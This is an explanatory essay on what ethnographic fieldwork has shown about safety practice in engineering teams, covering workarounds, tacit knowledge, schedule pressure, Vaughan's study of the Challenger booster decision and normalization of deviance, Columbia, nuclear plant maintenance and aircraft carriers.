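# What ethnographic fieldwork inside engineering teams has shown about safety practice

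## How researchers study engineers at work, and what they look for

In ethnography, a researcher spends a long period among the people studied, watching and often joining their work, and then explains that work in terms those people would recognise. Anthropologists developed the method to understand foreign cultures. Sociologists, anthropologists and software researchers have since used it to study engineers who build rockets, software, robots and self-driving cars. Part of their research concerns safety, including which tests engineers run or skip, who can delay a launch, and how a team decides that an odd result does not matter. Workarounds, tacit knowledge and schedule pressure explain much of what they found. The same questions now arise about frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but there is much less evidence about how engineers work there.

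Researchers distinguish between work as prescribed, the procedure on paper, and work as done, what people do in practice. Dittrich, Sharp and de Souza (2024), in *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts*, give the example of pair programming, in which two programmers share one task. Textbooks assign one to "drive" and the other to "navigate", but working pairs rarely keep to these roles. Such gaps can be harmless. The nursing study *I know I shouldn't but …* traces workarounds to rules and technologies based on how someone imagined the care, without input from the people who deliver it.

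This research grew out of studies of scientific laboratories. In the mid-1970s the French scholar Bruno Latour spent about two years in a biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and in 1979 he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar published *Laboratory Life*, which describes how the laboratory's staff turned instrument readings into accepted facts. The course slides *Studying laboratories* argue that if scientific knowledge is partly social, scholars should watch people make it, as they would watch any other social process. Laboratory staff spend much of their time getting equipment to work, so researchers could easily move on to studying engineers. Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired photocopiers, and several teams watched air traffic controllers. In 1999, after years of such studies, Wendy MacKay concluded that researchers did not know enough to simply take away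 the paper strips controllers used to track flights. Ethnographers have been studying software teams for more than 25 years.

### Inside the team

Researchers first have to negotiate access. They need a gatekeeper, usually a project manager or team lead whom the engineers trust, to clear the visit with the team and suggest the first one or two people to watch. Personal contacts help. In *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive*, Göde Both (2020) describes reaching a driverless-car project in Berlin through a friend who had written a thesis there. A company will normally also want a non-disclosure agreement and terms on intellectual property.

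Once inside the company, the researcher either takes part in the work or watches it. Companies seldom like visitors changing their code, and some of it is too specialised for a visitor to work on. At one firm, whose river-simulation software required doctoral-level mathematics, the fieldworker contributed by documenting the program's structure. Other researchers shadow one engineer through the working day, or follow an object, such as a bug report, from the support desk to the meeting where people decide what to do about it. Field notes record who was present, what they did and in what order, with as many of their exact words as possible. Dittrich and colleagues advise keeping the observer's guesses visibly separate from the observations, in another colour or on the other half of the page, and writing up fast-moving events by the end of the same day. Recordings of meetings help, though observers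 tend to lose concentration when they know a meeting is being recorded.

Engineers explain much of their behavior in short, unplanned interviews. When the researcher sees something odd, they ask about it at the next break and use the answers to decide what to watch next. When de Souza and a colleague wondered whether only new programmers behaved in a certain way, they watched senior programmers and found the same behavior.

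Researchers try to find the reason for a practice before judging it, which those with an engineering background find hard. One software team had no documentation of its program's architecture and did not want to write any, which is neglect by textbook standards. Follow-up interviews with people on other products turned up a reason. When a document exists, developers may stop talking to the architect, who then does not learn how they are changing the program or where the design is causing trouble.

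Fieldworkers traditionally leave when new observations stop adding anything, a point called saturation. The ethnographer Both reached it in November 2015, more than three years after the first visit. Many projects end sooner. An observer who stays long enough for everything to seem normal will no longer notice a shortcut that an outsider would question. Researchers usually guard against this by talking regularly with colleagues outside the field site. They also show their findings to the team, who can say where the account is wrong.

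### Workarounds

A workaround is a departure from a prescribed procedure or tool that people make to get the work done. Researchers have often used the word without defining it; the review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* found a definition in fewer than 30% of its studies. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, read 84 papers and compared their definitions with the behaviour they described. Their own definition is the most exact: a workaround is another way to reach the same goal when something blocks the designed way, and it leaves the obstacle at least partly in place.

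*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) gives an example from insurance call centres. The software required operators to fill in certain fields before it would show a price, so they entered dummy data. The caller got a quote, but the customer records became less accurate, and the software still required the same fields on the next call.

A workaround is intentional, as when an operator invents a postcode to reach the next screen, whereas an error, such as mistyping the postcode, is not. Sabotage is also intentional, but its goal differs from that of the official procedure. An employee in a fire service told researchers about bringing in viruses from a child's computer, which took the IT staff two or three days to remove. The original study classed this as a workaround, but Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk object that no official procedure had the same goal. Alter's wider definition includes actions with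 purely personal goals, even fraud by insiders. The narrower definition is better for questions of safety, because the hard cases are those in which an engineer breaks a rule while wanting the rocket to fly or the software to work as much as the rule's author did.

Officially approved exceptions are harder to separate from workarounds. A workable test is whether the departure went through a route the organisation provides, with a record and someone who answers for the decision. Dittrich and colleagues describe an exception that meets this test, in which a steering group decided to deviate from its company's standard project model and used that same model to make the deviation visible to everyone else. When managers tolerate a shortcut because repairing the software would cost too much, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk still count it as a workaround, since the flaw remains. Approval can also be tacit,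 which leaves nothing for a later reviewer to find. In one of Alter's cases, a hotel's marketing manager paid privately for a network connection that got round the company's internet limits, with the tacit support of an immediate boss and the general manager.

Workarounds are not necessarily dangerous. Hospital studies link them to medical errors, but many arose from bad technology or unworkable routines, and Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk think they may have prevented more errors than they caused.

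### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and in some cases cannot. The classic demonstration is Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how physics laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Anyone who had built the simple version once could build another in a few days.

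In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build the same type of laser. He interviewed their members and toured the equipment, and later added interviews at five laboratories in North America. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Scientists described two attempts to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

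The electrodes caused particular trouble. The source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and left the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both lasers worked. The newcomers had needed to know which details did not matter, which they could not learn from the equations.

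Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. Other knowledge did not exist yet. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Collins also concedes that a new experimental technique is an unusually favourable case for the argument. Still, secrecy does not easily explain the failures with go-betweens. Some tacit knowledge can be written down once somebody notices it, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) suggests a small addition to experimental reports that would help others repeat the work. This matters for safety because a complete set of documents does not guarantee that a new team can do what the old one did.

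### Schedule pressure

Schedule pressure is pressure from deadlines, launch dates or short funding that changes what gets checked, and how well. Software researchers have tried to put a number on the pressure itself. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and collected their measures, among them this one:

pressure = (estimated time − time agreed with the customer) / estimated time

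One measure of schedule pressure is the fraction cut from the engineers' estimate. If they estimate ten months and the company agrees to eight, the pressure is 0.2. Other researchers ask people whether they feel short of time. These measures can differ because a team with a generous contract may still feel rushed if earlier work ran late.

Most of the high-quality studies in the review report higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure, though some teams, such as the ground crew of Apollo 13, have worked exceptionally well in extreme haste. Testing comes last before a release, just ahead of the most critical deadlines, so the two missing months in the example may well be the months meant for testing. Somebody then has to decide which tests to drop. That decision matters most for safety, and the formula's figure of 0.2 leaves it out. Researchers could observe it by watching the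 team, but only three of the 102 papers that Kuutila and colleagues found were ethnographic.

### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

The first five rows of this table are ranked from strongest to weakest as evidence of what engineers ordinarily do. Accident investigations are not included in that ranking because they provide weak evidence about ordinary days, even though their evidence about a single event is very strong.

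| Kind of evidence | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Long observation (months or years) | What people do, including things they would not think to mention | How common the practice is elsewhere |
| Short observation (days or weeks) | Routines that repeat quickly, such as daily meetings | Claims about rare events or slow change |
| Historical ethnography (a past group's working culture, from documents and interviews) | How judgements shifted over years, in words written at the time | Claims about talk and know-how that left no trace |
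| Interviews | People's reasons, and events that no observer saw | That people do what they describe |
| Company self-reports | Facts that only the company holds, and its stated commitments | That nothing important is missing |
| Accident investigations | A detailed reconstruction of one failure | That the same conduct was unusual, or usually harmful |

Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle's booster-rocket engineers is the leading historical ethnography in this field. Ranking it below direct observation is a judgement about the type of evidence, and a thorough historical study can be more useful than a hurried visit.

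Interviews rank lower because people leave out what seems too ordinary to mention or what they are not supposed to be doing, and workarounds are often both. Answers can also depend on who is asked, so interviewing only one group can hide a disagreement. Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the investigation into the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle Columbia, said that every manager had denied any schedule pressure and every ordinary worker had reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

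Accident investigators have more resources than ethnographers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to its *Executive Summary*. But investigators work back from a known disaster, so every skipped check or ignored warning they find will look like a cause. The same checks may have been skipped before many uneventful launches that nobody investigated, and without those launches for comparison it is hard to tell how much any one skipped check mattered. Witnesses also know the outcome, and some have blame to avoid.

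Companies shape the evidence before anyone publishes it. They choose whom to let in, so firms that refuse are missing from the literature. Most agreements between companies and universities also give the company a procedure for reviewing and accepting publications. Dittrich and colleagues recommend that the engineers check what a text reveals about them before management sees it, and that researchers promise not to disclose findings to which the team objects. These rules are reasonable, because an engineer who ignored a procedure may suffer if a colleague or manager recognises them in a published account, and disguising the company's name does not prevent that. But combined with company review, the rules let either the people described or their employer block an embarrassing finding.

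A year of fieldwork usually covers one team or a handful, which is too few to estimate a rate for the industry. An explanation found at one site can still be checked at others. If engineers at one firm skip a review because the only person able to do it is always busy, a researcher at the next firm knows to ask who does the reviews and how much time they have. Confidence in the explanation grows as separate studies in different trades find the same thing.

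## The engineers of the space shuttle's booster rockets

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) learned that engineers had been finding heat damage in these joints for years, and that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that the engineers and the managers at NASA, the US space agency, had mostly followed the rules. Vaughan had begun studying the case as an example of misconduct, since many people had concluded that NASA managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

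### The evidence and the first hypothesis

Vaughan could not go back and watch the booster engineers at work, so she wrote a historical ethnography. The Commission could demand every NASA document about the boosters, and it left more than 122,000 pages in the National Archives. The archive also held transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and almost 60% of the people they interviewed never testified to the Commission. Vaughan used the Freedom of Information Act to get the engineers' risk assessments for every launch. She also interviewed participants, but waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, because by then she knew enough to ask them questions that the Commission had not asked.

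Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how her explanation changed. She started with her own theory that competition and scarce money push organisations to break rules while regulators fail to deter them. To test it, she picked the three most controversial rule violations the Commission had reported. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules, and she gave up the hypothesis.

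One of the disputes was about the word "waived." Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, had waived a launch constraint before every flight since July 1985, and Commission members took this to mean that he had ignored it. Inside NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before each flight, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the review and granted an exception. The phrase "acceptable risk" caused a similar dispute. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found it in the booster charts and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase in the charts for other shuttle parts. NASA regarded the shuttle as experimental, and its procedures required engineers to state before each flight whether they accepted the remaining risks.

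### How engineers came to accept damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The designers expected no hot gas to touch either ring and included the second as a backup.

The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown. Thiokol's engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They had calculated that the pressure would tighten the joint, but the metal parts bent away from each other by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened their grip on the rings. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged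 was "unacceptable". Engineers fitted larger rings and thicker shims, and NASA certified the joint in 1980.

Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when it eroded the primary ring of one joint by 0.053 inches. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty, which could focus the gas into a jet. For the next two years, no recovered booster showed similar damage in the joints between segments. During that time, further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so they took the joint off the list of parts with a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases.

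The damage returned in February 1984, on flight 41-B. This time Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at about three times the motor's normal pressure. That left a margin of about 5%, and NASA approved the next flight on the understanding that some erosion might occur.

A safety check was making the damage more common. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the rings, and they had raised the pressure because the putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. The higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty. The Commission counted one damaged segment joint in the first nine flights, when the test pressure was usually 50 or 100 pounds per square inch. After the pressure rose to 200, more than half of all missions had a damaged joint. Thiokol and NASA both knew about this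 effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

The damage on two flights in 1985 should have been harder to accept. In January, flight 51-C launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two segment joints and heated the second ring in one of them. Thiokol told NASA that cold made such leaks more likely, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". In June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had launched in April. They found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The second ring had also lost some rubber, but it had held.

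The engineers explained that their limit of 0.090 inches assumed that the primary ring sealed, and that this one had probably been faulty from the start. A leak test at 100 pounds had missed the fault, so they would now test nozzle joints at 200. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, and the next shuttle flew in July with a waiver. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the joints between segments.

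Vaughan found the same sequence in launch after launch. Engineers noticed an anomaly and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, the decision became a precedent for the next one. Each step was small and came with calculations or test results.

She also found that managers and engineers had made these decisions together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had drawn up the earlier risk assessments themselves. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, told the Commission that one set of test results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

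Vaughan sometimes plays down the engineers' worries. She reads Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe", in a July 1985 memo, as a routine label that NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. But in the same memo Boisjoly wrote of an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight if Thiokol did not set up a team to fix the joint. Thiokol set one up in August. By October Robert Ebeling, who managed the assembly of the motors, had written a report that began with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Ebeling told colleagues on the team that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but later admitted he had not told "the right people". The engineers had agreed that the shuttle could fly while they worked on a repair, but some were losing confidence in that agreement.

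### The teleconference

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone, and the Commission later took testimony from many of them.

Thiokol's engineers were worried about timing. When a booster ignites, its joints open within a fraction of a second, and the rubber O-rings have to spring outward to keep the gap closed. Cold rubber is stiff, and Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring leaked in the first 170 milliseconds, the second ring could still seal the joint, but after 330 milliseconds it probably could not. A primary ring slowed by the cold might therefore fail too late for the second ring to seal the joint. In bench tests at 100°F, the rubber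 stayed in contact with a moving metal plate. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

Boisjoly had also inspected the boosters from the cold flight a year before. On one joint, soot had turned the grease between the rings jet black over almost a third of the circumference. Someone on the line objected that a flight in October 1985 had leaked soot as well, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more. When the others asked for numbers, Boisjoly had none and could only say that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

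Boisjoly's judgement rested partly on tacit knowledge he had gained by handling the burned parts, and photographs did not convey enough of it to people who had not handled them. Each earlier decision to accept erosion had come with a calculated limit and a laboratory result, but the case against launching had no such limit. Thiokol recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F, but that was only the temperature of the coldest previous flight, on which the company had called the damage acceptable. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

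The participants compared temperatures only among flights with damaged joints, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without any clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights might have helped, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had done so. The Commission did, and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission knew the outcome when it chose what to compare.

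George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, called Thiokol's recommendation appalling but refused to launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager in the room then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers decided to recommend the launch.

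Lund later explained the change of mind to the Commission. In every earlier review, Thiokol had to show NASA that its motors were ready to fly. That night, Lund said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. Boisjoly had noticed the same reversal. This reversal decided the outcome because the evidence was too thin to prove either case. Uncertainty about how the rings behaved below 53°F would have delayed the launch under the usual rule, but now it counted in favour of going ahead.

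When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. People in Alabama and Florida had not heard the argument in Utah. Later that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships. Mulloy did not mention the seals, because he thought his own level of management had settled the matter and no launch rule applied. The people who gave the final approval never learned that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. The Commission lists the joint temperature at launch as 31°F.

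### Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for the process by which a group comes to treat repeated signs of danger as acceptable. "Deviance" here means a departure from the designers' expectation that no gas would reach the rings. The people who analysed the damage flight by flight had come to see flying with it as normal, though it looked like misconduct to outsiders who learned about the damage after the accident. Vaughan adds two conditions to explain why the group kept going for so long and why nobody stopped it.

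Vaughan calls the first condition the culture of production. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle programme and judged the agency by its efficiency, so NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule. Engineers also learn during their training to expect tight budgets and deadlines, and to look for a solution that is good enough. They therefore felt schedule pressure without being ordered to hurry. As one engineer told investigators, nobody has to say that the schedule matters "when you see people working evenings and weekends". These pressures also affected which problems got attention. A booster manager told Vaughan about spending far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank in the sea, whereas eroded rings had so far cost NASA very little.

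Her second condition is structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. Before each launch, the boosters went through four levels of review. Reviews at the lowest level involved day-long arguments over thick packages of charts, while those at the highest might cover two pages in ten minutes. The Commission found that after the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature became a single page that did not. Outside safety inspectors depended on the same engineers to tell them what was serious. The warnings also arrived in a confusing order, with several undamaged flights sometimes following a damaged one. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents attributes disasters to the complexity of the technology itself, but Vaughan puts more weight on how people organised the work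 around it.

The engineers held the required reviews and managers signed the required waivers, so the boosters are a poor example of a workaround. The decision to fly came from following the procedure, and an inspector checking for compliance would have found most of the paperwork in order.

Vaughan's statement that nobody violated any rules is too strong. The Commission cites a NASA requirement that Marshall report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never heard about the constraint imposed for the erosion problem. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer asked NASA to mark the problem as closed although nobody had solved it, and later explained to the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." A clerk then entered it as closed, so the launch constraint did not come up in Challenger's final review. These reporting failures occurred alongside years of decisions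 that did follow the rules.

### Does the account excuse the managers?

If everyone was conforming to a shared culture, it is hard to say who was responsible. The Commission had blamed managers. It concluded that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission decided that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew about the hazard, or should have known, and failed to act promptly. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly was angry and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

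Vaughan accepts that her explanation is deterministic, but defends it on several grounds. She argues that reckless managers would not have delayed launches as often as NASA did. NASA had already postponed Challenger's last flight three times, and the engineers who opposed that launch had earlier won a two-month delay to another. She also thinks the Commission heard a biased sample. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. Her main reply is that only replacing the managers would not have prevented similar decisions, because their successors would have faced the same pressures.

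Of the people who read the manuscript, only Boisjoly disputed Vaughan's interpretation. This is modest support, since the readers included managers whom the Commission had blamed and Vaughan had largely cleared of misconduct. Her theory also explains why the objections failed better than it explains why only some people objected. During the break in the teleconference, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing with the NASA managers and told them that he would not want to defend the launch to a board of inquiry. He worked under the same deadlines and in the same profession as the people who stayed silent. People can also still be responsible for choices that their culture made likely. When the Commission asked Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, whether he had personally decided not to take the dispute higher, he confirmed that he had.

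### A term that spread

Many people now use "normalization of deviance" for any rule-breaking that has become a habit. An early example is the Publishers Weekly review of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which described an organisation that accepted "corner-cutting". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also explains the term through departures from safety protocols. Vaughan says that the concept helps explain misconduct where it does occur, but insists that the NASA case was a mistake rather than misconduct. She has also suggested that it might apply much more widely, to child-welfare agencies that overlook abuse in foster families and even to changes in sexual morality.

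The wider use of the term hides a difference in how the two problems can be found. A manager can tell that a team has stopped following a sound checklist by comparing its work with the checklist. The booster engineers would have passed that test. Finding their problem required comparing the decisions of 1985 with the original expectation that no gas would touch the seals, and asking how the limit had moved so far.

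### Columbia

Vaughan ended her 1996 book with a warning that NASA was cutting budgets and putting production first again. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. A few days after the accident the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan remarks that Dittemore's predecessor might have said the same about the O-rings before 1986.

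The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that the accident was a product of the shuttle programme's history and management rather than a random event. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes its finding that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board listed schedule pressure and years of limited resources among the causes. It also found a pattern of acceptance much like the one Vaughan had described. Thiokol had at least calculated a limit for erosion, whereas CAIB found that NASA had tolerated the foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification" and that the programme's safety staff had stayed silent.

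Vaughan testified before the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*, so its findings were not an independent test of her theory. Her 1996 warning is better evidence because she published it seven years before the accident, although it gave no date and named no particular part of the shuttle. Most of NASA's top administrators had also changed since Challenger, as she had pointed out at the time, so it is hard to blame the second accident on the individuals involved in the first.

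## Plants and ships where rules and practice stayed close

Challenger was launched even though NASA's booster engineers mostly followed their procedures. Fieldworkers have also studied dangerous organisations that rarely have serious accidents, including nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. There they watched operating and maintenance crews, who run or repair equipment that someone else designed. These crews do the same job many times and usually know what the finished job should look like, whereas design engineers often have to judge something nobody has tried, such as how a rubber seal will perform at 31°F. Studies of the crews therefore provide better evidence about how to keep rules workable than about how to judge a new risk.

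### Maintenance at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants shut down periodically to refuel, and maintenance crews use the shutdown for hundreds of repairs, tests and upgrades. A long shutdown costs the owner revenue, so the crews work to a tight schedule. The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier studied these shutdowns at four plants in France and the United States. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) compares two American plants that she visited in 1992 and 1993 and calls A1 and A2.

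Both American plants required "verbatim compliance", which meant following procedures exactly as written. But no set of procedures covers everything, and some contain mistakes. A mechanic at A2 said that crews easily reach a point where the procedure does not work, but "if you fail to follow it you're in big trouble". The crew can then wait, quietly do something else, or get someone to change the procedure.

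At the first French plant that Bourrier studied, the procedures had gaps, and managers tacitly relied on workers' skill to fill them. Workers quietly did so, because they had little choice if they wanted to seem competent and keep some independence. They also found their own ways around the rules when waiting for an official change would have threatened their schedule.

Bourrier found that crews at both American plants followed the formal rules because they could get a procedure changed quickly. Her theory had predicted otherwise. She belonged to a French school of sociology which holds that people never strictly obey formal rules and use them to gain power over their colleagues.

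A1 had as many "section engineers" as foremen. These engineers were authorised to revise procedures, and during a shutdown they worked in the foremen's offices. A worker who hit a problem told the foreman, the foreman asked the engineer, and both signed the change, usually within a short time. The workers did not resent having to ask, since their union also did not want them to take initiative outside their defined jobs.

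At A2 the foreman and crew wrote the change together. If it affected equipment important for safety, a committee of the plant's top managers had to approve it first. The committee met every morning, and at other times if necessary, so that workers would not be tempted to bypass a slow approval. Bourrier watched its meetings and noticed that the managers focused more on how the foreman and crew had worked out that the procedure needed changing, and did not examine every technical detail.

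The American plants, A1 and A2, differed from the French plant in that someone with the authority to change a rule was nearby and had time for the crew's request. The French workers knew what was wrong with a procedure but had no official way to change it quickly enough, so they worked around it. Unlike a workaround, an official revision also corrects the procedure for the next crew.

Speed required a lot of staff time. A1's planning centre employed almost 100 people and prepared each shutdown for 18 months. Management froze the schedule four months beforehand and discouraged even good late ideas, because they might upset compromises that departments had spent months negotiating. A2's planning office had only 37 people, but its senior managers had to be available almost constantly.

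The French plant also had an impressive safety record, so the comparison is better evidence of why workers followed the rules than of whether following them prevented accidents. Bourrier (2003) reports that some specialists consider small everyday departures from the rules healthy, because operators who never deviate lose their sense of where the system's limits are. She replies that researchers should still look for harmful departures, though she concedes that telling them from good ones is very difficult. When rules are officially revised, someone at least reviews each change, but this is not a complete safeguard, since normalization of deviance at NASA happened through signed approvals.

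### Aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which had far fewer accidents than their technology seemed to make likely. They chose the US air traffic control system, a Californian electricity company and two of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on the carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. The team followed them, under four different captains, through training off California and across the Pacific.

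Half of a carrier's officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. The researchers saw some of the expected harm, such as improvements that disappeared when the people who made them left. But they also credited the turnover with keeping the ships safe. Since somebody was always new, nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another. New officers questioned old habits and long-serving sailors defended them, so even standard procedures got regular scrutiny.

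Much of what newcomers had to learn was tacit knowledge. The manuals covered individual tasks and recorded past mistakes, but rarely explained how to fit the tasks together. One senior chief petty officer said of the written guidance, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it." One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the ship's planning model and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane overboard. Chief petty officers, many of whom had worked in one specialty for years, carried this knowledge from ship to ship.

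Aircraft carriers have a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations authority often moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if he or she saw a danger, without first asking a superior. Sailors were not punished if they turned out to be wrong, and were often praised publicly if they were right. Officers planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing with one another, and rarely needed an order from above to reach a decision. At Thiokol, by contrast, Boisjoly and Thompson could object to a launch but had no power to stop it.

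The crews also checked each other constantly. Four engines below deck controlled the cables that caught landing aircraft, and a separate team set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming plane. As many as a dozen people might listen to the settings over the ship's communications. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no record of an aircraft lost to a setting error.

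Schedule pressure was still a problem. On one carrier, the Navy cut the training period by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. They also suggested that the Enterprise may have run aground off San Diego partly because the Navy had combined two exercises into one. In their view, this "can-do" organisation was reluctant until very late to say it was not ready.

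### A survey test of what ethnographers report

Ethnographers of dangerous trades often meet workers who trust their own judgement more than the rules. Lumberjacks in one such study complained that the required face shields stopped them from seeing what was happening in the trees. They may have been right, but one in five of them had an accident every year. In *Formal and Informal Safety Management*, Mascini, Bacharias and Abaaziz used a questionnaire to test whether craft knowledge and discretion are associated with safer work. They sent it to 856 maintenance workers and managers at a Dutch energy company, and 265 (31%) replied.

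In the questionnaire, respondents reported how far the company used tacit knowledge, for example by having experienced workers train newcomers on the job. They also reported how much discretion workers had and how much formal safety management there was, such as rules, courses and inspections. They then reported their own unsafe behaviour and their accidents and near accidents over the past two years.

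The effects below are in standard deviations. The last column is each effect on unsafe behaviour multiplied by 0.21, the strength of the link between unsafe behaviour and accidents.

| One standard deviation more of | Unsafe behaviour | Accidents and near accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived use of tacit knowledge | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Perceived formal safety management | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Perceived discretion | +0.14 | +0.03 |

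Perceived use of tacit knowledge was associated with fewer accidents and perceived discretion with more, but both effects were tiny, and the whole model explained only 9% of the variation in accidents. More discretion was associated with less unsafe behaviour (−0.28) among workers who approved of using discretion in safety matters, and with more (+0.21) among those who disapproved.

The result for discretion follows partly from the wording of the questions. To measure discretion, Mascini and colleagues asked workers, among other things, whether they could use their own judgement even when this meant breaking rules. One of their questions on unsafe behaviour was how often workers deviated from safety procedures. A worker who says yes to the first is more likely to report frequent deviations, whether or not anyone was in danger. The tacit-knowledge scale also covers more than tacit knowledge.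 It included a question about whether the company involved workers in developing new safety procedures, which resembles what foremen and crews did at A2. The survey is at least consistent with the idea that workers' knowledge helps most when it gets into the rules, although a single survey at one company cannot establish causation.

### Reliable or lucky?

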